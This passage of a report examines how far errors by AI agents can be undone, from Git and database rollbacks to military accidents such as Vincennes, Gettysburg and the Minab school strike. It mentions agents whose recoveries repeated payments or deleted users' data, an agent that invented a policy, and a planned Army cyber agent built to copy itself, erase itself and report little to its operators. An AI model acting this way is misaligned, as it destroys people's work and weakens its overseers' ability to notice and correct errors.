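The same problem appeared in Git, the program most developers use to keep a history of their code. Its documented command for undoing the latest saved change restored the earlier state after an ordinary change by the agent. But if a colleague had since saved another change, the command undid the colleague's change and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. When the agent's change had completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

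In the tests on SQLite, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported a perfect repair. When the undo first checked for later changes, it stopped without deleting the row.

Reversing a single value worked better. An undo that changed a row back only if it still held the agent's value preserved other people's later edits to other rows. If someone had since edited the same row, the undo did nothing, and a person would have had to decide which value was right.

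The two authors designed these small tests to probe particular claims, and the edits always came one after another. The tests show that a correct restoration can destroy legitimate work, but not how often it does.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work a restoration can erase. If a shop takes 40 orders an hour, restoring a copy from just before the error erases 40 orders if staff notice after one hour and 1,200 if they notice after 30 hours. Staff would then have to add those orders back by hand.

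### Snapshots and compensating steps

Some researchers are building an undo function into the systems that run agents, so that recovery doesn't depend on what each owner has set up. The simplest method is to save a *snapshot*, a copy of the agent's working environment, before a risky step and restore it if the step goes wrong.

The snapshot has to include everything that the step could change. *DeltaBox: Millisecond-Scale Sandbox Checkpoint and Rollback for Stateful AI Agents* (2026) explains that if a snapshot includes only files, a program running during the rollback still holds in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk. Restoring only the program leaves its memory older than the files.

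The agent's context needs to be saved along with its environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both together, so that they can be restored to the same moment. It also gives the agent information from the failed attempt, which should help it avoid repeating the mistake.

Such snapshots are fast. *DeltaBox* reports that common methods of copying a file system take 10 to 100 milliseconds, and that copying a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer, takes 0.2 to 2 seconds. Restoring the machine takes less than a second. Copying the whole machine before every step of a 500-step task would add 100 seconds to 17 minutes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving only what has changed since the previous copy, which takes less time.

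Faster snapshots would probably have done little for PocketOS, which had to wait for Railway to restore a copy that already existed.

Snapshots don't work for steps that change other companies' systems, such as bookings and payments. For these, engineers use the *saga* pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987. They divide a long task into short steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it. Suppose an agent reserves a hall, pays a deposit and then finds that no caterer is available. The system works backwards, first requesting a refund and then cancelling the reservation. The order matters because the venue may refund a deposit only while the booking still exists.

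Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system called SagaLLM that uses a language model to write the compensating steps when it plans the task. Another system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM because the model must also work out which details each compensating step needs, and it could invent them. For example, a refund meant to correct one error could have the wrong booking number and cause another.

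Agents without prepared compensating steps have to improvise. In the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, a block of code had failed after part of its work took effect, and the agent then rewrote the block. Two thirds of these recoveries repeated something that had already happened, such as a payment. The rest deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A simple check for repeated calls found only 41% of the harmful recoveries.

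### Where engineered undo stops

Snapshots and sagas are of little use once an action affects anything outside the systems the operator controls. Restoring the agent's computer to its state before it sent an email does not remove the email from the recipient's inbox. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses sagas for its rollbacks and acknowledges that they cannot unsend an email.

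Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from faults, includes faults that strike after an outside system has made a change but before it confirms the change. If an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier and the connection then fails, repeating the request may pay the supplier twice, while giving up may leave the supplier unpaid. The usual solution is to give every request a unique number so that the bank can recognise a repeat, but this requires the bank's cooperation. *Agent libOS* (2026) compares several such systems and concludes that a log on the agent's side is not enough to guarantee outside effects.

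An operator can instead block irreversible actions. Kang and colleagues tested a filter that looks for steps that would reverse each proposed action and scores the sequence by its weakest step. If an agent wants to change a booking, which it can reverse, and notify an outside party, which it cannot, the whole sequence scores zero and the filter refuses it.

The filter improved agents' average scores on simulated customer service tasks in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. The strongest model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173, which shows that refusing steps without an undo can also block a lot of useful work. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether the filter made the agents safer.

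A less drastic option is to delay the action, as Railway's 48-hour window does for deletions. An email service can likewise hold each message for a minute so that the sender can cancel it.

Research on this kind of recovery is still fairly thin. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more work on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes, and calls rollback the rarest capability.

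### What a military experiment would have to measure

An equivalent military experiment could start with scripted errors and then move on to live agents. Agents could help headquarters staff during an exercise while testers insert errors, such as a wrong grid reference in a strike recommendation, a supply order for the wrong unit or a report addressed to the wrong ally. The testers would record when each error occurred, when someone noticed it, when the correction took effect and when it became too late to prevent the harm.

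Experiments should also vary the delay before anyone reacts. A ten-minute delay made no difference in the scripted database tests but could decide the outcome in many military cases. Suppose there are 100 inserted errors, of which 50 have a time to harm of two hours, 30 of ten minutes and 20 of one minute. A staff that needs 30 minutes to notice and correct an error can prevent harm in 50 cases. If accurate reports from the agents cut this to five minutes, the staff can prevent harm in 80. The last 20 cases need a response within a minute, which probably means an automatic check or a person who approves the action beforehand. Experiments should therefore report how *r* changes with response time, because a single average would hide these differences.

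The experiment would also need to measure disclosure. Kaya and colleagues planned to measure whether agents exposed protected records, but never built that part of the scoring. In a military exercise, a separate team could play the enemy and act on whatever it observed. The testers would compare its decisions with those in runs without the error. If that team still behaved differently after the staff corrected the error, the correction would not have undone the disclosure.

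A repair should count only once it reaches everyone who relied on the wrong information. Correcting a location in the agent's records doesn't help a unit that has already left for the wrong place. Testers would also have to look for harm that the repair itself causes. For example, restoring a snapshot can erase newer reports along with the mistake.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge the quality of repairs. It presents 50 tasks in which an agent must recover from harm on an ordinary computer, along with people's ratings of recovery plans on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness and the avoidance of new harm. People tended to prefer fast, narrow repairs to thorough ones, but two people rating the same pair of plans often disagreed. The method assumes that someone has already detected the harm, so it does not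 measure how long detection takes.

Finally, the testers would have to decide in advance what counts as a loss. MySQL's rate of permanent loss was 15.3% if a lost backup copy counted and 7.2% if it didn't. Losses in a military experiment would vary much more, from a wasted journey to a death, and the testers should report severity separately from reversibility. They would also need many different scenarios, because repeating the same one adds little independent evidence. Running them all would be expensive if every run needed a human staff.

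The closest published military studies appear to be reviews and simulations that address other questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models in simulated military decisions and measures legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. These measures describe the models' choices but not whether anyone could correct a bad one in time.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and ran no experiment of their own. Among other things, they want testers to demonstrate that a correction reaches every record and agent that depends on the wrong information "within mission timelines". They note that current agents often fail to keep corrections consistent once information has spread between several agents. They also warn that staff have the least time to intervene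 when operations move fastest. However, they leave the assessment of human supervision to future research, so the review does not report how long people take to notice an error and decide what to do.

Even a good exercise could measure only some of these quantities. The database researchers could find out what was reversible because they ran the real software and tried to recover the data. In a simulated strike, the testers must set how long the missile flies and whether anyone can divert it, so the results will reflect those assumptions. An exercise can show how quickly people and agents notice an error and respond, but the time to harm has to come from data on real weapons and accidents.

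## Military accidents: how long there was to stop the harm

Real accidents are useful here because investigators have measured some of the times between error and harm, which a military exercise would have to assume. In most of the cases below, people misread older automation, trusted it too much or made the mistake without its help. Modern AI software reportedly played some part in one case, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. No published investigation has blamed an agent built on a language model, so the cases cannot show how, or how often, such agents fail in military work.

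### Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had taken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles, and its tapes recorded both the radar data and the buttons that operators pressed. Investigators used them to reconstruct the airliner's last minutes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In Greenwich Mean Time, the events ran roughly as follows:

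- **06:47.** The airliner takes off, and Vincennes detects it 47 nautical miles away.
- **06:49 to 06:50.** Vincennes starts to broadcast warnings. An operator picks up a military identification code and reports an F-14.
- **06:51.** Vincennes tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away.
- **06:52.** The aircraft passes 20 miles. The captain, Will Rogers, decides to wait.
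- **Shortly after 06:53:45.** An operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending, although it is climbing.
- **06:54:05.** Rogers turns the firing key.
- **06:54:22.** Two missiles leave the ship. They hit the airliner 21 seconds later.

Vincennes had tracked the airliner for 7 minutes and 5 seconds when Rogers decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat from the air for about four of those minutes, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers had less than a minute to decide. The missiles hit 38 seconds after Rogers turned the key.

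Throughout the encounter, the ship had the information that could have saved the airliner. Aegis had collected accurate data showing an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route. The operator had pointed his equipment at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner, so the military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground there. The reports of a descent contradicted the reporting operator's own screen. The officer advising Rogers had the same information but passed the reports on without checking, and the large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Another sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's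 *The Fog of War*.

Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no electronic signs of an attack. The wait did not help, because in the next two minutes his crew wrongly told him that the aircraft was descending. Three other crew members supported the operator who reported the descent, but investigators could not establish that they had reached the same conclusion independently. If they simply believed the operator, their support was not a check on his report.

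Senior officers disagreed about how much this error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct altitude would have changed the decision, because so much else was uncertain and so little time was left. In that case, the crew needed more time or a different rule about unidentified aircraft. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, in which case a glance at a screen, which the crew had time for, could have prevented 290 deaths. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft harmless and regretted not pressing Vincennes to identify it again.

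Crowe recommended that Aegis show on its large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He found no culpable conduct on board, and the Defense Secretary withdrew an administrative censure of one officer. Both were judgments by the US military on its own people. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible, because its boats had started the gun battle and its airliner had not answered the warnings.

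### Patriot

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in March 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 analysis that found the operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Because he did not check the recommendation, extra time would not have helped.

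The crews expected heavy missile attacks, but friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of combat. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a recommendation to fire would have been wrong about half the time. The real error rate is unknown, and many sorties never came near a battery, but the example shows why a crew that trusts a fairly accurate system can still shoot down friendly aircraft.

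The battery that shot down the Tornado also had no quick way to check with anyone else. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery.

The US Army now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews typically still use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Patriot systems had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The rule for aircraft alone would not have protected either of them, because it applies only to targets the system has recognised as aircraft.

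### Gettysburg

In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, mistook two US F/A-18s for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group attacking ships in the Red Sea. The jets were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg fired one missile at each of them between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, according to the Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

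The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. In the second jet, the pilot switched on the afterburners and told his colleague to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. There were no casualties or major injuries, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

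People noticed the error almost at once. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer saw signs that what the ships had labelled a cruise missile was a friendly aircraft, and then somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire or tell Gettysburg to break off for almost five minutes. An immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet. It could have mattered for a third jet, which Gettysburg had also targeted but did not fire at.

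If the error began with the equipment, the Navy had weeks to correct it. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been failing, and that evening it was down for about three hours. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also had frequent faults, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and labelled the two returning jets "unknown".

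Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Vincennes crew misreported correct information from their equipment, while the Gettysburg crew believed faulty equipment. A general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would therefore have helped in only one of the two cases.

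The Navy removed the captain in January 2025. It also found that the identification fault affected other types of ship, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, and introduced 15 training measures. The jet could not be recovered, but fixing the software could protect other aircraft from being misidentified.

### An accidental launch

An accidental launch happens without a decision to fire, so nobody has a chance to reconsider. On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it detected the missile at 6:43 p.m., seven minutes before it came down near the town of Mian Channu. The missile was unarmed, and nobody died.

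Two days later India's defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the air force dismissed three officers after a court of inquiry concluded that they had departed from standard procedures.

About seven minutes passed between the detection of the missile India had fired by accident and its impact. Pakistan's foreign ministry asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. The ministry also complained that India had not told Pakistan about the accident immediately. A call would not have stopped the missile, but it could have lowered the risk of a much more harmful Pakistani counterattack, launched on the assumption that India had meant to fire. India had until impact to stop the missile, but its time to explain the accident depended on how long Pakistan's commanders were willing to wait.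 The accident counts as a near miss because they did not counterattack.

### Minab and Kabul

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

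The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still classified it as a military site. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst reportedly noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

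After that analyst's note, there were more than six years in which somebody could have corrected the record. The information existed, as it did on the Vincennes, but it never reached anyone who could start correcting it.

There was much less time to stop the harm at the end. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, which uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data.

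Officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials' accounts suggest that staff relied on the software for a check it was not performing. The wrong classification of the school was already in the records, so the accounts do not establish that the software misidentified it. They also do not establish how much the software contributed to the school's place among the recommended targets for the first day. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on autonomous weapons, cites press reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude within Maven during the war, but no published finding connects Claude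 to this strike.

A person might also have caught the error. After a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, the Pentagon had built up teams to prevent civilian harm. The drone's crew had followed one victim's car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack. The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch. The operators missed the child, and the Pentagon took 19 days to admit the mistake.

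By 2026 the Pentagon had cut most of the new teams. Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from the teams reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon had adopted this safeguard because of an earlier irreversible error, but it is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Within a week, investigators thought US responsibility was likely, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding.

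Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it said it had already caught some anomalies. In October 2026, senior Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the investigators' report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other militaries and software makers still cannot read the official account of Minab, whereas Grigorev himself published a detailed account of his deleted database.

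Less is publicly known about the three F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in the same war. CENTCOM did not say in its announcement how long the Kuwaiti crews had to decide.

### Messages that people have already read

A false message is easier to correct than a missile strike, but the correction only changes what people believe from then on. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. It ended, "This is not a drill." The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US communications, found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill with a recording that wrongly contained the same phrase. The employee said he had believed the attack was real.

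The warning went out at 8:07 a.m. Within about three minutes the agency had confirmed with the US military that there was no missile. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped the warning from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. It had no prepared correction for phones, and its staff were unsure whether they needed federal approval to send one. They sent it at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

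Nearly all of the delay came after the agency knew the alert was false, and a prepared message could have prevented most of it. Even a correction at 8:10 would have come after people had begun running for shelter and phoning their families to say goodbye. It could have shortened their fear but not prevented the first three minutes of it, and some of them may hesitate to believe the next warning. The agency later prepared a cancellation message for future use and required a second person to confirm each alert.

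A disclosure, unlike a false message, can't be corrected, because what the reader learned is true. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, sent the times of planned air strikes on the Houthis to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, had mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the group.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had sent the information about two to four hours before the strikes, and that this created a risk to the operation and the pilots. Hegseth, who has the authority to decide what is classified, called the report an exoneration.

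Nobody in the group noticed Goldberg's presence. Officials learned of it nine days after the strikes, when he contacted them before publishing his story. By then the leak could no longer endanger the pilots. It caused them no known harm, mainly because Goldberg kept the details to himself until the operation was over.

A request to disregard the messages would only have told him that they were genuine. But if officials had noticed within an hour, they could have postponed the strikes or changed the routes, making the leaked times useless to the Houthis. Commanders can compensate for some disclosures by changing the plan, because a plan no longer needs to be secret once it has been carried out or replaced. Doing so takes fuel and effort and may mean losing a good opportunity, and it doesn't protect lasting secrets such as an informant's identity.

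### False warnings caught in time

Some of the most dangerous military errors did no lasting damage because people caught them quickly enough. On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch because data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Officers checked data directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and identified the false alarm in less than ten minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, along with the plane from which the president could command a nuclear war.

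On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then many more. Duty staff telephoned NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. The staff told bomber crews, who had already started their engines, to shut them down. Engineers blamed a faulty computer chip for inserting digits into routine messages where the number of missiles should have been zero. The chip caused another false alarm three days later. The US government's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reviewed the failures in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD moved its software tests to a separate facility.

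The checks worked because the sensors were independent of the faulty computers and could be consulted by phone. On Vincennes, by contrast, several people repeated one man's misreading. The early responses to the warning were also reversible, since a bomber crew can switch off its engines and a fighter can land.

The margin was still narrow. A missile launched from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine could take much less. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A check lasting up to ten minutes fits within the half hour but might not fit within the president's few minutes. Stopping this kind of error in time can therefore depend on whether leaders feel obliged to respond before the missiles land.

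### Payments, refunds and repairs

Cursor refunded the customer's payment after the invented policy. Governments also pay people after military errors, but the money is very different from what those people lost.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported in 1988 that the US had apologised for shooting down Iran Air 655 and told Iran it would offer compensation to the families. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The US agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each, without admitting legal liability. The settlement took more than seven years, much longer than Cursor's refund.

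The passengers were dead, so the money went to their relatives, who had suffered a loss of their own and in many cases had also lost the person who supported them. A death is not compensable in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because no payment can bring about a state equivalent to the one before it. Nearly all of the loss remains, so *s* in the formula for expected loss is close to 1.

The size of a payment depends largely on the payer's rules. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US commanders could usually pay up to $2,500 for a civilian death as a *condolence payment*, which expresses sympathy without admitting fault. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments but did not publish the amount. A payment can keep a household out of poverty, and an apology can matter a great deal. Both are worth giving promptly, but a planner who counts them as repairs will badly underestimate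 the harm.

Military errors that damage only equipment are much more like civilian errors. In February 2025 the carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, and nobody was hurt. Workers in Greece removed damaged parts of the hull and made it watertight. The carrier then returned to combat operations in the Red Sea, with full repairs postponed until its next overhaul. The Navy lost time and money, as Mastiff did when it had to re-edit its television season. Gettysburg's error led to the same kind of loss only because both crew members got out of the jet before the missile hit.

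### The times compared

Where an error has more than one reasonable starting point, the table gives both times.

| Error | Time to harm | When people able to act knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes shoots down Iran Air 655, 1988 | Between four and five minutes from the F-14 report; 38 seconds from the firing key | After the missiles hit | 290 deaths; settlement in 1996 |
| Patriot shoots down a Tornado, 2003 | About a minute to decide, then the missile's flight | After the missile hit | Two deaths |
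| Patriot shoots down an F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | After the missile hit | One death |
| India launches a BrahMos by accident, 2022 | About seven minutes from detection to impact; unknown for a Pakistani response | Unclear; India explained after two days | No deaths |
| Gettysburg fires at two F/A-18s, 2024 | Weeks from the first equipment faults; seconds from launch | Within about a minute, but no cease-fire order for almost five | One jet lost, crew safe |
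| US drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | About eight hours of surveillance; two minutes from the child's appearance on video | After the strike; public admission took 19 days | Ten deaths; condolence payments offered |
| US missiles hit a school in Minab, 2026 | More than six years from an analyst's note; minutes for much of the final target list | Within hours of the strike | More than 150 deaths |
| Hawaii's false missile alert, 2018 | Almost none, because people reacted as they read it | About three minutes; correction to phones after 38 | Widespread fear |
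| Yemen strike times shared on Signal, 2025 | Two to four hours | Nine days after the strikes | No known harm to the pilots |
| NORAD's false warning, 1979 | About half an hour for a missile from the Soviet Union; three to seven minutes for a president's decision | Less than ten minutes | Aircraft took off, then stood down |
| False warnings from a faulty chip, 1980 | Possibly much less than half an hour, for missiles from submarines | Minutes | Bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down |

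## Military tasks, rules and designs: which errors can still be stopped

Older automation played a part in many military accidents, and US forces now also use language models every day, mainly for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Many of these users probably just ask a chatbot questions. Agents that take steps themselves are newer, and the harm they can do depends heavily on the task.

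The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Usual time to harm | Usual means of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Days to months | Correct the document and send it again |
| Logistics | Days to years | Cancel, reroute or reorder |
| Intelligence summaries | Minutes to years, until somebody relies on the mistake | Correct the summary and tell everyone who read it |
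| Draft orders | No harm before release | Edit or delete the draft |
| Released orders | Minutes to hours | Countermand the order, though the enemy may have seen the response |
| Cyber operations | Seconds to minutes | Restore the damaged system, if its owner has a backup |
| Fires (artillery, missiles and other strikes) | Seconds to minutes after launch | Sometimes divert the weapon; nothing after impact |

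### What agents do now

Pentagon officials have encouraged staff to use GenAI.mil for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). If a report contains a wrong figure, the Pentagon can send a corrected version, and the error does little harm unless Congress has already acted on the figure.

Classification is also paperwork, but some of its errors are permanent. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a pilot in October 2026 that uses AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information. If the software marks a harmless document as secret, somebody can change the label later, but if an outsider reads a secret document that it marked as releasable, changing the label can't undo the disclosure.

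Logistics errors are mostly reversible but can be very slow to repair. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US military, is still preparing its data for AI planning tools, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). An agency official said that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver. If an agent underestimates demand for such a part and a planner notices that week, she can correct the forecast before it causes a delay. If she notices a year later, the forecast is just as easy to correct, but the part will arrive a year late.

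An agent built by an Army team has already cut the work on a spot report, a short account of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Officials can use the saved time to check the report or to act sooner. Checking increases *r*, the share of errors that people repair in time, while acting sooner reduces the time to harm. Whether the agent's errors become easier or harder to stop therefore depends partly on how officials use the saved time.

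In the same article, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, warns about summaries. An agent might combine maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected, into a list of the units most likely to have trouble over the next 60 days. If the agent shows that list to the wrong person, it discloses information that no single document contained, even though no secret file has leaked.

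Other agents help commanders plan. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project described in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, aims to provide planning help and automated workflows. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. If that is accurate, a person still has to make a decision before an agent's error can lead to a strike, though a commander with only minutes to decide may approve whatever the agents recommend.

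That arrangement may not last. NDTV also reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing the change, to anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that an Army memorandum of 1 October called for faster fielding of autonomous fires by fiscal year 2028. Such weapons do not necessarily use language models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for the planned command.

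Cyber operations are probably where a language-model agent would first act against an enemy with little supervision. The US Army has asked companies for an agent, under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE, that would enter an enemy network, find targets, copy itself to nearby devices and then erase itself. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept, says nobody knows whether a working version exists. The Army's documents define "neutralizing" a target as disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it, so the term covers both reversible and irreversible actions.

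The planned agent would also be hard to correct. It is meant to report back as little as possible, which would help it hide but make its operators slower to notice mistakes. Experts warned that it could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to its target. If it damaged the utility's computers and then erased itself, the utility would have to work out what had happened without the agent's records, whereas the owner in the PocketOS case knew what was missing.

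Slow detection is a problem for ordinary military AI too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, too few to give a reliable percentage, and some were at an early stage. If nobody monitors a tool, even its reversible errors may go unnoticed until they cause harm.

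### How a draft becomes permanent

Suppose an agent drafts an order for a supply convoy and mistakenly routes it over a bridge that an enemy drone unit is watching. At 9:00 the order exists only on a staff officer's screen, and she can correct it by editing one line. At 10:00 the commander releases it to twelve units, so a correction has to reach all twelve. By 11:00 some of them have written their own orders based on it, and the staff may not know about these. At noon the trucks leave. The commander can still call them back, but this wastes some fuel and delays the delivery. At 12:40 the drone unit sees them. From then on the enemy knows the route, and a few minutes later it may be too late to save the trucks.

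The agent made one error and took no further action. The error went from restorable to irreversible on Waghmare and Sufi's scale in less than four hours because other people acted on it.

A draft is easiest to check just before release, when there is one copy and one person deciding. But the check works only if the reviewer knows something that isn't in the draft. An officer who reads that the convoy will cross the northern bridge will find nothing wrong unless she knows where the enemy drones are.

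Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a person to review and approve AI changes to functions that matter for security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for military orders could treat every location an agent supplies as unverified until a person has checked it against an independent source.

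It can be hard to tell which step releases a weapon. After the Tornado shootdown, the US Army put Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status as a preparation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the change triggered an automatic engagement that destroyed the US Navy F/A-18. The director had either forgotten this would happen or never knew. Agents could make the same mistake with a tool whose name suggests that it only prepares something, so testers need to establish what each tool does in every mode.

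### Rules that depend on reversibility

Military law already distinguishes between attacks that people can still stop and those they cannot. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds all states.

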